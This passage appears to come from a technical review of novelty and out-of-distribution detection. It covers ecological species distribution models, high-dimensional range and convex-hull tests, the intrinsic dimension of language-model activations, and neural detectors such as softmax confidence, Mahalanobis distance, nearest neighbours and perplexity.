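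Novelty had a statistically clear but small effect, lowering AUROC by about 0.01 for each one-unit increase on the study's standardized scale. Feng and colleagues measured novelty as the average distance of a whole test region from the center of the training data, so their result doesn't show how well distance predicts the error at a single place. They also measured how much the correlations between climate variables differed between the training and test regions. Larger differences lowered AUROC by about as much as novelty did, and the two measures were almost unrelated when they applied models to a separate area. If hot places are wet in one region and dry in another, a model that learned to use heat as a stand-in for rain will fail in the second region, even if the average distance is small.

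How much novelty increases error also depends on the model. In *Transferability of correlative and process‐based species distribution models revisited*, Higgins, Larcombe and colleagues (2021) trained models on Australian records of 157 plant species and tested them on records from the rest of the world. They compared Maxent with a model that simulates a plant's growth month by month from temperature, soil moisture, sunlight and nitrogen. A critic had objected that their original comparison gave Maxent unsuitable climate variables, so they added a version of Maxent with the 19 BIOCLIM variables.

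| Model | Median AUROC, training data | Median AUROC, outside Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Maxent, monthly climate | 0.992 | 0.594 |
| Maxent, BIOCLIM variables | 0.988 | 0.628 |
| Growth model, standard version | 0.971 | 0.703 |
| Growth model, Farquhar version | 0.969 | 0.777 |

The four models' ranking on foreign records was the reverse of their ranking on the training data. All four became less likely to predict a foreign record correctly as the climate became less like the training climate, but the Farquhar version of the growth model declined most slowly. Models can therefore have quite different errors at the same novelty score. The comparison may exaggerate the growth model's advantage, because the researchers used default settings and chose the original climate data to suit that model.

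### Sardines in a marine heatwave

Between 2014 and 2016, parts of the California Current, off the US West Coast, were up to 6 °C warmer than usual. In *Predictability of Species Distributions Deteriorates Under Novel Environmental Conditions*, Muhling and colleagues (2020) used this heatwave to test five kinds of model that predict where survey nets will catch adult and larval sardine and anchovy. They trained the models on half of the data from 2003 to 2013, then tested them on the other half and on data from 2014 to 2018.

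On held-out data from the earlier years, AUROC was generally above 0.7 for all four groups. For adult sardine it fell to about 0.5 in the later years, which is no better than guessing. The models predicted very few sardines in water above 18 °C because the earlier surveys had caught few there. In the later years, surveys off southern California often caught them in water as warm as 21.7 °C. Larval anchovy remained predictable, mainly because anchovy kept spawning in the same places at the same times of year, a pattern the models could learn from latitude, longitude and month.

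The drop might have come from testing the models on years they hadn't seen, rather than from the unusual conditions in those years. To check, the researchers trained new models on 2008 to 2018, which included the heatwave, and tested them on 2003 to 2007, when temperatures were near average. The new models generally did better on these unseen years than the original models did on the heatwave, so the unusual conditions probably explain much of the original loss. But the new models for adult anchovy still lost substantial skill in the near-average years, partly because anchovy were rarer then.

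Warm water doesn't fully explain the sardine result either. Some of the fish in the warm water may have come from a southern population, so Muhling and colleagues retrained and retested the models using only data from water below 16.7 °C, where surveyors assume sardines belong to the northern population. AUROC for 2014 to 2018 was still below 0.6. The sardines' relationship with their environment had changed even at familiar temperatures. By then there were fewer sardines and more of them were young, and young sardines may not migrate as far north.

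A check on every input might still have warned about the cooler water, because sardine stock size, an input to many of the models, also left its training range. But anchovy stock size left its training range too, so the check could also have warned about larval anchovy, which the models predicted well.

### Two parts of an error

The sardine models could have failed because they had too little data from warm water or because the sardines' behavior had changed. Let *f* be a model's prediction for some input, *m* the true average outcome for that input under the conditions in which the training data were collected, and *m′* the true average where or when someone uses the model. The model's error is then

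f − m′ = (f − m) + (m − m′)

The first part is the model's error in learning the old relation, which tends to be larger where training data are sparse. The second is how much the relation has changed. In the earlier example of a valley where disease kills privet, *f* and *m* are both 0.9 and *m′* is 0.6. The whole error of 0.3 comes from the second part, which novelty scores can't detect because they use only the inputs. The two parts can also cancel. A model that wrongly predicted 0.6 before the disease arrived would be right afterwards.

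Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *FLUXtrapolation*, measured how much both the inputs and the relation changed in real data. They used hourly readings from 207 sites with towers that measure how much carbon and water pass between the land and the air. The models predict these exchanges from 13 inputs, such as air temperature, the dryness of the air and satellite measures of vegetation. The benchmark has three tests, each with its own training data:

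- later years at sites in the training data
- 40 randomly chosen sites that were not in the training data
- the 40 hottest sites, after training only on cooler ones

The researchers measured how much the inputs had changed by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The more often it succeeds, the more the inputs differ. By this measure, inputs from the later years were the least novel and those from the hottest sites were the most novel.

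To measure how much the relation had changed, they trained a model on the training data and weighted the test cases to match the mix of inputs in the training data. If the classifier gives an input a probability *s* of coming from the test data, its weight is (1 − *s*)/*s*. An input with *s* = 0.5 therefore has a weight of 1, one with *s* = 0.75 has a weight of 1/3, and one with *s* = 0.25 has a weight of 3. The researchers dropped test inputs with *s* of 0.9 or more because the training data contain almost no similar inputs. If the weighted error is still higher than the error on held-out training data, the relation has probably changed.

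For water loss from plants and soil, this increase in error was pronounced in later years and at the hottest sites but smaller at the randomly chosen sites. The relation therefore changed more in the later years, where the inputs were most familiar, than at the randomly chosen sites, where they were less familiar. Fries and colleagues point out that the models have no data on causes such as soil and the plants growing beneath the trees.

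The errors in predicting water loss, in the benchmark's scaled units, were as follows:

| | Later years | Random new sites | Hottest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median hourly error, best model | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Hourly error at the 90th percentile, best model | 6.4 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Hourly error at the 90th percentile, constant prediction | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Seasonal error at the 90th percentile, best model | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

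The hourly errors rise with novelty, but so do the errors from predicting the same value every hour. In all three tests, the best model's 90th-percentile error is about half that of the constant prediction. Some of the increase may therefore come from water loss varying more at hot sites, which would make it harder to predict even with plenty of data. This comparison is rough, because the constant prediction also does worse when the average at the test sites differs from the training average. For seasonal values, the hottest sites were no harder to predict than the random ones.

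### When novel inputs are easy

A model can predict the outcome for a novel input well if the relation is simple and the model continues it correctly. Suppose an outcome rises by 2 units per degree, and the training data are accurate and cover 10 to 26 °C. An input of 32 °C is equally novel for a straight line and a random forest fitted to these data. The line predicts the outcome correctly, but the random forest's prediction is about 12 units too low because it can't go beyond the range of outcomes in its training data.

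A species' requirements can also make its distribution easy to predict in a novel place. In *Species distribution model predictability doesn't always decline under novel temperature conditions*, Allyn, Brodie and colleagues simulated fish off the West Coast and the northeastern United States. They trained boosted regression trees on data from 1985 to 2004 and predicted where the fish would be from 2005 to 2020. Skill generally fell as conditions became more novel, but it sometimes rose when the new temperatures were close to the best ones for the species. This is plausible because, outside the range of the training data, boosted regression trees repeat the value from the edge of that range, which works if suitability is high on both sides of the edge.

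Novel conditions also need not cause errors if they lie beyond a limit of the species' tolerance that the training data show. Qiao and colleagues suggest that some of their algorithms beat guessing in novel conditions because the training region often contained one such limit. But MESS gives the same score to conditions equally far above or below the training range, even if the data show the species' limit on only one side.

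### When familiar inputs are hard

*Recommendations for quantifying and reducing uncertainty in climate projections of species distributions* (Brodie, Smith and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest example of low novelty with a large loss of skill. Brodie, Smith and colleagues simulated three fish species off the US West Coast from 1985 to 2100, resembling albacore tuna, northern anchovy and sablefish. They trained models on the years up to 2010 and compared predictions for later years with the simulated truth. They also measured how much of the area had novel conditions, using the same software that calculates ExDet.

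By 2100, conditions were novel in 28% of the area for the tuna-like fish but only 4% for the sablefish-like one. Yet the models lost more skill for the sablefish-like fish, so someone relying on the novelty map would have trusted the wrong predictions. The simulated sablefish went through 20-year phases of good and poor breeding, which the models didn't include, whereas the tuna responded mainly to the environment.

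The models' skill for the tuna-like and anchovy-like fish also rose and fell from decade to decade, following changes in the ocean such as the amount of zooplankton (the tiny animals these fish eat), while novelty barely varied. The simulated fish responded to zooplankton, but the models had only surface chlorophyll as a stand-in for it, and chlorophyll can stay at familiar levels while the amount of zooplankton changes.

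Barriers to dispersal cause a similar error. A plant may never have reached a valley with an ideal climate, so a model that correctly identifies the climate as suitable will be wrong about whether the plant is there. The training data can also contain absences caused by these barriers rather than by climate. Collecting more records from the same area would lower the novelty scores without correcting the resulting error. In the 760-species experiment, most algorithms made their largest errors for species with broad niches, few records and suitable habitat they had not reached.

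Species can also occupy different climates at different times. *No analog climates and shifting realized niches* compared the climates where plants grew in North America between 21,000 and 15,000 years ago with those where they grow now, and tested whether models trained on the older pollen could predict 20th-century distributions. According to *Venturing Into the Unknown*, models trained on late-glacial pollen have predicted present-day plant distributions poorly. One explanation is truncated niches, meaning that the plants may always have tolerated climates that did not previously exist in the region. In that case, the climate is novel and the observed relation between species and climate also changes, so a correct warning that the climate is novel would not show which of the two caused the error.

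Adaptation, other species and human activity can also change where a species lives, and *Modeling the Historical and Future Potential Global Distribution of the Pepper Weevil* lists all three among the limits of its projections. A competitor may drive a plant out of places it used to occupy, and irrigation may let a crop pest live in places that would otherwise be too dry. If these causes were measured and added to the model, some of the hidden changes would appear as novel inputs, such as an unusual number of competitors.

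A variable that predicts well in a species' native region can become useless elsewhere, even if the species doesn't change. *Relating Habitat Suitability and Survival Rates in a Phylogenetic Framework* transferred models of maples to the United Kingdom. Extreme winter cold limits the Japanese maple in its native region but is rare in the UK, so the climate variables that worked best in the native region no longer did in the UK. If most UK winters are similar to the milder winters in the native region, a range check won't flag them. The model's prediction that winter is no obstacle may be correct, but the model still can't be used to distinguish good sites from bad ones.

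### What a low score allows

If researchers tested the model on comparable inputs, a user can expect roughly the same average error on new inputs with low novelty scores. This assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome still holds and that unmeasured causes vary about as much as they did in the training data. *Present and Future Climatic Suitability of Castilleja tenuiflora in Mexico* presents its projections as conditional on the plant's relation to climate staying stable, which a low novelty score can't show.

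A low novelty score also doesn't make an individual prediction likely to be right. If a model's validation error was large, its expected error is large in familiar places too. Even after Muhling and colleagues trained the adult sardine models on data from the whole period, including the heatwave, the models did only poorly to fairly well, so more familiar inputs would not have been enough to make them reliable.

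The choice of variables also limits the conclusion. *Venturing Into the Unknown* modeled invasive species on sub-Antarctic islands, whose climate is unlike the rest of the world's, and found that the choice of variables was an important source of uncertainty. It recommends reporting that uncertainty, as ecologists now routinely do for the choice of algorithm. Leaving out a variable whose values are unusual on an island can make the island seem less novel without making the prediction more accurate.

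An ecologist who replaces a flagged prediction with zero is making a new prediction. That prediction needs its own evidence, because a high novelty score doesn't show that the true value is zero.

Checks for a changed relation should include outcomes for familiar inputs. From 2014 onward, the sardine models were failing in cool water too, so catches there could have revealed a problem that a map of sea temperatures could not.

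## Why range and hull tests break down in high dimensions

The cane toad models used eight climate variables. A language model such as Qwen3-8B represents each word or word fragment as 4,096 numbers. An ecologist's range check on these numbers might flag nearly every input or almost none, depending mainly on the number of training examples.

### The chance of being inside every range

Suppose *N* training values of a variable and one new value are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. If we sort all *N* + 1 values, the new one is equally likely to be in any position. It is outside the training range only if it comes first or last, so its chance of being inside is (*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1). With *d* independent variables, the chance of being inside every range is

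((N − 1)/(N + 1))ᵈ

which is close to *e* to the power −2*d*/*N* when *N* is large.

| Variables | Inside every range, 1,000 training points | Inside every range, 1,000,000 training points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 99.8% |
| 4,096 | 0.03% | 99.2% |

None of these new points is unusual, so every warning is a false alarm. With 1,000 training points, the 19 BIOCLIM variables would cause false alarms for about 4% of places even if the variables were independent. With 4,096 variables, MESS would be negative for 99.97% of ordinary inputs.

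More data reduces the false alarms. With 4,096 variables, about half of ordinary inputs pass the range test with 11,800 training points, and 99% pass with a million. But the test then misses almost every unusual combination of values. An input with all 4,096 variables at their 99th percentiles would pass, although it would essentially never occur if the variables were independent.

Range tests reject fewer ordinary inputs when the variables are correlated. With five training sites, a new site's temperature has a 67% chance of being within range. The chance that both temperature and rainfall are within range is 44% if they are independent, but 67% if they are perfectly correlated, because the second check adds nothing. If the 4,096 activations were copies of only 100 independent variables, 82% of ordinary inputs would pass with 1,000 training points.

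Weak correlations help much less. If each activation were a different mixture of the 100 variables, most pairs would be only weakly correlated, and the box would again reject most ordinary inputs.

Correlation also has no effect on the average number of variables outside their range, which is 2*d*/(*N* + 1), or about 8 for 4,096 variables and 1,000 training points. It only changes how these violations are spread across inputs. With perfect correlation, about one input in 500 has all 4,096 variables out of range and the rest have none. A count of out-of-range variables can therefore be more useful than a yes-or-no check, if users compare it with the counts for ordinary inputs. Eight violations would be unremarkable here, but 500 might be worth investigating.

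### The convex hull

The convex hull is always inside the box, so it excludes at least as many points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use King and Zeng's definition of extrapolation as prediction outside the hull of the training data. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull. If so, neural networks that recognize images accurately are nearly always extrapolating, and being outside the hull is only weak evidence that a prediction is wrong.

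In the simplest case, the hull test fails because the data set has fewer points than dimensions. Three points in a room always lie on a flat plane, and a fourth point placed at random will almost certainly miss it. Similarly, 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions lie in a flat subspace of at most 999 dimensions. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, point out that a new point will almost never lie in that subspace, which makes the hull test useless.

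For larger data sets, Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem about points spread uniformly through a *d*-dimensional ball. They state that as *d* grows, the chance that a new point is inside the hull approaches 0 with fewer than 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points and 1 with more. They attribute this to a 1988 proof, but that proof concerns whether every point in a sample is outside the hull of the others.

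A new point is much less likely to be inside the hull of *N* others than at least one of *N* points is to be inside the hull of the rest. *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (Sidorov, 2018) gives upper bounds of *N*/2ᵈ for the first probability and about *N*²/2ᵈ for the second. The second bound is larger because any of the *N* points could be inside. Similarly, a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday, but each person has only about a 6% chance of sharing theirs with someone else in the group.

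The theorem is therefore wrong for data sets above its threshold, which is about 10¹³ points in 100 dimensions. With 10²⁰ points, the theorem suggests that a new point is almost certainly inside the hull, but Sidorov's bound puts the chance below 1 in 10 billion. The argument still holds because it needs only the other half of the theorem, that a new point is almost certainly outside the hull when there are fewer than 10¹³ points. It would take far more than 10¹³ points to change that.

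Real data don't fill a ball uniformly, and they often have far fewer degrees of freedom than variables. This didn't help when Balestriero and colleagues simulated points along a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The number of points needed to keep new ones inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole curve. But when the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding more surrounding dimensions made no difference.

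Curvature can put new points outside the hull even when one number is enough to locate them, as the angle is on a circle. If the training data are points on a circle, their hull is a polygon that touches the circle only at those points. Any new point on the circle is therefore outside the hull, however close it is to the training points.

The researchers then ran ImageNet photographs through ResNet-18, an image classifier that represents each photograph as 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and calculated how many of 100,000 test photographs fell inside the hull of about a million training photographs.

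| Share of test photographs inside the hull | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| Same network with random weights | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| Random linear projection of the pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |

Using all 512 numbers could not raise these shares, because a point inside the full hull is also inside the hull for any selection of its coordinates. Training turns a useless network with random weights into an accurate one, but it slightly reduced the share of photographs inside the hull. Hull membership therefore does not capture most of what makes the trained network's predictions good.

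The hull test already fails at 20 dimensions, about the number of BIOCLIM variables. Climate variables are often strongly correlated, though, so more new points should fall inside the hull than if the variables were independent. The test can be more useful on problems with fewer variables. Barbiero and colleagues examined 109 classification data sets with between 2 and 3,758 variables and concluded that separating test points inside the hull from those outside helps assess how well a model generalizes. They also warn that a point just outside the hull but near training data may be easier to predict than one inside it in a sparse region.

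### Looking for fewer coordinates

In his reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometry but objects to measuring the hull in the network's raw activations. He gives an example of two artificial neurons that respond most strongly to different positions along a line. As an input moves between two training positions, the pair of responses follows a curve. The hull of the two training responses is the straight segment joining the curve's ends. Every position in between is inside the hull on the line, but the responses to it are outside the hull in activation space.

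He recovered the simpler coordinates with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. His classifiers recognized handwritten digits or small photographs, and each had 128 activations in its last hidden layer. He replaced these activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and checked whether the classifier remained as accurate. On simulated data with a known number of dimensions, accuracy stopped improving once the autoencoder used that many numbers, as it should.

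Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the real classifiers' accuracy, and more accurate classifiers needed fewer. Almost all the test images were inside the hull of the training images with eight or fewer numbers, but about half were with 16.

The two results are compatible, since Balestriero and colleagues also found 90% of photographs inside the hull when they used only ten dimensions. The researchers differ over which coordinates to use. Bonnasse-Gahot has a good reason for using fewer, because the classifier works just as well with them. But those coordinates may not be enough to detect novelty. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct only training activations, so compression could discard what is unusual about a new input and place it among familiar ones.

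Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to reduce the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube to two dimensions. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but in the resulting plots many looked surrounded by other corners. A two-dimensional plot that shows a new input in the middle of the training data is therefore poor evidence that the input is familiar.

With 16 coordinates, enough test images were inside and outside the hull for Bonnasse-Gahot to test whether hull membership or distance better predicted a correct label. Images closer to their nearest training image were more likely to be labelled correctly, whether he measured distance in the 128 activations or the 16 coordinates. Once he accounted for distance, being inside the hull had no reliable effect. This pattern held for most combinations of data and network. The main exception was the simpler type of network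 on photographs. It labelled them poorly and didn't show the pattern for some distance measures.

### The dimension of language-model activations

Both studies used image classifiers. Researchers have since measured the dimension of language models' activations, and their results range from about 20 to more than 10,000. Much of this gap arises because "dimension" has two meanings. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the data lie. The *linear dimension* is the number of straight directions needed to reach all the data. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a linear dimension of 2.

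A common way to estimate intrinsic dimension uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbors. In *k* dimensions, the number of points within a small distance *r* grows in proportion to *rᵏ*, so the second neighbor is more than *x* times as far away as the first with probability 1/*xᵏ*. The median ratio of the two distances is therefore 2 in one dimension but only about 1.035 in 20 dimensions. The method infers a high dimension when the two distances are nearly equal.

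With this method, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated a peak intrinsic dimension of about 19 to 22 in each of six models, although their representations contained 768 to 2,048 numbers. In models with more than 3,500 numbers per representation, *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also found estimates far below that number. The estimates usually change from layer to layer. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) studied 28 models answering multiple-choice questions and found that the estimate rose through the middle layers and then fell. In most models, the peak came close to the layer where the model's answer settled.

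Linear dimensions are much larger. In *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, Kim (2026) examined 58 language models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. For each layer, Kim counted the directions needed to reconstruct a set of internal activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that the original and the reconstruction point in the same direction. Reconstruction required an average of 61% of the available directions in Qwen2.5-3B and about 10,500 directions per layer in LLaMA-3-8B. These counts depend on the similarity threshold, and lowering it to 0.97 reduced Qwen's share to 43%.

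Kim measured activations at a wider point inside each layer, so the counts aren't directly comparable with the estimates of about 20. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) measured both linear and intrinsic dimension in the same components of a network. The two were similar in early layers, but in later layers the linear dimension kept rising while the intrinsic dimension peaked and fell, which suggests that the data there lie on more curved surfaces.

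A low intrinsic dimension doesn't fix the hull test, because the hull depends on the linear dimension. If points are spread uniformly in a 10,500-dimensional ball, it takes at least 10^3000 training points to give a new point an even chance of falling inside the hull. Activations are less evenly distributed, but no realistic data set has anywhere near that many points.

### What the low estimates mean

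*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that estimates of intrinsic dimension can't be tracking the true dimension of a network's activations, even with a consistent bias. Almost all network layers limit how much they can stretch the distance between two inputs, and a function with such a limit can't raise the intrinsic dimension, yet the estimates usually rise in early layers. An estimate of 20 therefore doesn't justify concluding that 20 well-chosen coordinates would describe a language model's activations.

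A language model has a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many texts of a given length and finitely many representations of them. Formally, these representations have dimension zero because they are a set of isolated points. This result describes what happens as distances shrink to zero, but a novelty detector compares texts that are some distance apart. The argument about rising estimates is more damaging in practice because it undermines comparisons between layers at the distances researchers actually use.

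Schulte and Rügamer attribute the rise in estimated dimension to representations spreading apart. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbors are at distances 1 and 2, and a later layer moves them to 11 and 12. The ratio of the larger distance to the smaller falls from 2 to 1.09. If these ratios were typical, the estimated dimension would rise from 1 to 8, even though the layer only added 10 to each distance. In the models they studied, the estimates closely followed how evenly the activations' variance was spread over linear directions, and the researchers suggest interpreting the estimates as a measure of that evenness.

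Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the choice of texts. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared representations of nouns and prepositions in 10,000 passages each. Nouns had the higher estimated dimension, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When the researchers used 25 words of each type, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

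The reversal happens because passages ending in the same word tend to cluster together. With 400 passages per word, a point's 128 nearest neighbors can all end in the same word, so the estimate reflects how that word varies between contexts. With four passages per word, most of the 128 neighbors must end in other words, so the estimate reflects how different words are arranged. Osman and colleagues calculated that the switch begins when the number of different words equals the number of passages divided by the number of neighbors, here 10,000/128, or about 78. All eight models they tested switched where the formula predicted.

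Nearest-neighbor measures of novelty could have the same problem. A request may be close to many training examples only because they all end in the same word. The effect should be weaker in the last layers, where neighbors less often shared a final word.

### What remains of extrapolation

If 99% of ordinary inputs are outside the hull, then being outside it is no reason to distrust a prediction. But some inputs outside the hull are better supported than others, since one can be close to hundreds of training examples while another is unlike any of them. For example, if the training points lie on a circle, a new point on the circle halfway between two close neighbors is outside the hull, and so is a point far from all of them.

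Distance can distinguish these cases, but it becomes less informative as the number of independent variables grows, because each added variable leaves fewer close neighbors. About 30% of values from a standard normal distribution are within 1 of the value 1.5. With two such variables, Barbiero and colleagues' figures imply that about 5% of points are within a distance of 1 from (1.5, 1.5) if the variables are uncorrelated, compared with 20% if they are perfectly correlated.

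With enough independent variables, a new point is about equally far from every training point. Suppose there are 1,000 training points and every variable has a standard normal distribution. With 20 variables, a typical new point is about 4 units from its nearest training point and 9 from its farthest. With 4,096, the distances are about 88 and 93, so the nearest training point is hardly more similar to the new point than the farthest is. Distance therefore remains useful for neural networks only to the extent that their activations strongly depend on one another. The low intrinsic-dimension estimates are some evidence that they do, though the figure of 20 shouldn't be taken literally.

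Extrapolation is then a matter of degree, and an input's distance from the training data is hard to interpret without knowing how far away ordinary new inputs usually are. A distance of 88 would be alarming if they were typically 40 away, but normal if they were also about 88 away. Held-out inputs can provide this comparison, as they do for the area of applicability, even if nearly all of them are outside the hull.

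## Measuring novelty inside a neural network

Detectors for neural networks use held-out inputs for this comparison. Each detector turns an input into a single score, and researchers usually set the cutoff so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. They then report the AUROC or the *miss rate*, which is the share of novel inputs that also pass. (Machine-learning papers call the miss rate FPR95, because they count a pass as the positive result.)

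### Confidence in the answer

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class *c* = exp(logit of *c*) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed scoring each input by its largest softmax probability. For example, softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score is 0.67. Inputs that score below a chosen cutoff count as novel.

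This simple method works fairly well. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it separated familiar images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The probabilities themselves are misleading, though. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The method still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the classifier was usually more confident about real digits.

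Confidence can also rise with distance from the training data. Suppose a model's logit for "present" rises by 0.5 for each degree above 15 °C. Its confidence is 0.62 at P, 0.996 at the hottest training site and 0.9998 at Q. A detector that flags confidence below a threshold would flag P at a much lower threshold than Q.

### Distance to the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured distance in the network's representation instead:

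1. Run the training inputs through the network and record their representations, usually from the layer before the logits.
2. Average the representations of each class to get its mean, *m*.
3. Calculate one covariance matrix, *S*, from the differences between each representation and the mean of its own class.
4. For a new representation *z*, calculate (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m) for every class and keep the smallest value.

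This resembles ExDet's combination score, but with one center per class instead of one for all the data. We can apply it to the eight sites by treating temperature and rainfall as the representation and assuming again that the species lives at the three warmest training sites. The class means are 12 °C and 500 mm for "absent" and 22 °C and 1,000 mm for "present". The within-class variances are 8 for temperature and 12,000 for rainfall, and the covariance is 240. The squared distance to the nearer mean is at most 3.3 for the training sites. It is 3.3 for P, 20.8 for Q and 38.0 for R, so this measure detects both kinds of novelty.

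Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of house numbers. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence flagged 32% of the house numbers and the Mahalanobis distance flagged 55%. Adding distances from earlier layers raised the second figure to 91%, and slightly adjusting each image to bring it closer to its nearest class raised it further to 96%. Much of the information that distinguished the house numbers was therefore easier to find in the earlier layers than in the last one.

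Giving each class its own center solves the problem of an empty middle if the gap lies between classes. This doesn't help in tasks without classes, such as translation or summarization. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that a translation model's representations form several clusters, so a single mean describes them poorly.

Later methods keep the formula but change the representations it uses. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) first divides each representation by its length, because novel inputs with short representations otherwise looked familiar. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) moves extreme training representations toward the center before measuring distance, much as ecologists trim extreme records before calculating MESS. Researchers have also applied these distances to safety monitors such as *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which has only two classes, "safe" and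 "unsafe".

### Subtracting what all the classes share

Mahalanobis distance is worse at detecting novel inputs when they resemble the training data. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examined a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and tested on images from CIFAR-10. The novel images differed from familiar ones mainly in the 120 directions with the most variance. Both groups were about equally unusual in the remaining directions, but those directions contributed much of the total distance and obscured the difference.

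Their *relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts a background distance, which they calculate from the mean and covariance of all the training data without regard to class:

relative distance to class *c* = squared distance to class *c* − squared distance to the overall mean

The score is again the smallest value over the classes. In the CIFAR test, the subtraction raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. Another test used requests to a virtual assistant on topics absent from its training data. There, the subtraction raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92 when the language model had not been trained on the task. After such training, both distances gave an AUROC of about 0.98.

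The subtraction can also remove real evidence of novelty. It cancels everything except the directions that separate the class means, and *K* classes have at most *K* − 1 of these. With 100 classes, up to 99 directions remain, which is close to the 120 that mattered in the CIFAR test. With two classes, only one remains, and for the eight sites that direction is rainfall alone.

| Site | Squared distance to nearer class | Relative distance |
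|---|---|---|
| Training sites | 1.3 to 3.3 | −1.3 to 3.3 |
| P | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Q | 20.8 | −0.4 |
| R | 38.0 | −0.7 |

Q and R now look more familiar than P. Q has the same rainfall as two of the training sites, so its score would be −0.4 at any temperature. Relative distance is therefore suited to detecting novel inputs that fall between or beyond the known classes along the directions that separate them. It is a poor choice when there are few classes and inputs could be novel in any way.

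*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) confirms that the plain distance is poor at detecting novel images that resemble the training data. It reports that adjusting the covariance matrix improves detection with both the plain and the relative distance.

### Distance to the *k*-th nearest training input

Mahalanobis detectors assume that each class forms a roughly normal cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the representations of their classes failed a test of normality, so they used a method that doesn't need the assumption:

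1. Divide every training representation by its length, so that each has length 1.
2. Do the same for the new input.
3. Calculate its straight-line distance to every training representation and sort the results.
4. Use the *k*-th smallest distance as the score, with *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10.

With *k* = 1 this would resemble the dissimilarity index without importance weights. A larger *k* requires a minimum local density of training inputs. With *k* = 50, a new input counts as familiar exactly when at least 50 training inputs lie within the cutoff distance, so one stray training example can't make it look familiar.

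On five collections of novel images, the average miss rate was 29% for nearest neighbors and 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers, missing 9% against 28%, but worse on photographs of places, missing 84% against 48%. The ranking also depends on how researchers prepare the representations. *Mahalanobis++* applied the same scaling to length 1 and beat nearest neighbors in all of its own comparisons.

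That scaling removes differences in length, so a representation that points in the same direction as a training representation but is ten times as long has a distance of zero from it. A range check would probably flag such an extreme value.

### Perplexity and other scores for text

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) given the tokens before it. *Perplexity* is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. High perplexity means the model assigned the text low probability, so perplexity can serve as a novelty score without any stored training data.

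*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared perplexity-type scores with classifier confidence on 14 pairs of data sets. The perplexity-type scores were consistently better when the background of the text changed, such as its style or domain, but were worse when its meaning changed, such as when it belonged to a new class. Both generally failed on examples designed to be difficult.

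Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, compared several detectors on a model trained to summarize BBC articles. They gave the model news from other publishers, online posts and chat conversations. The table shows the AUROC of each score when calculated from the model's output.

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Average of four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 0.64 |
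| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| AP-OOD | 0.94 | 0.96 |

For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity was worse than guessing. Summarizers trained on the BBC are known to respond to some CNN articles with a stock sentence about image copyright. This may be part of the reason, since a model can produce a stock sentence with high probability even when it has nothing to do with the article. Nearest neighbors beat the Mahalanobis distance here, but the Mahalanobis distance did better when both used the representation of the input.

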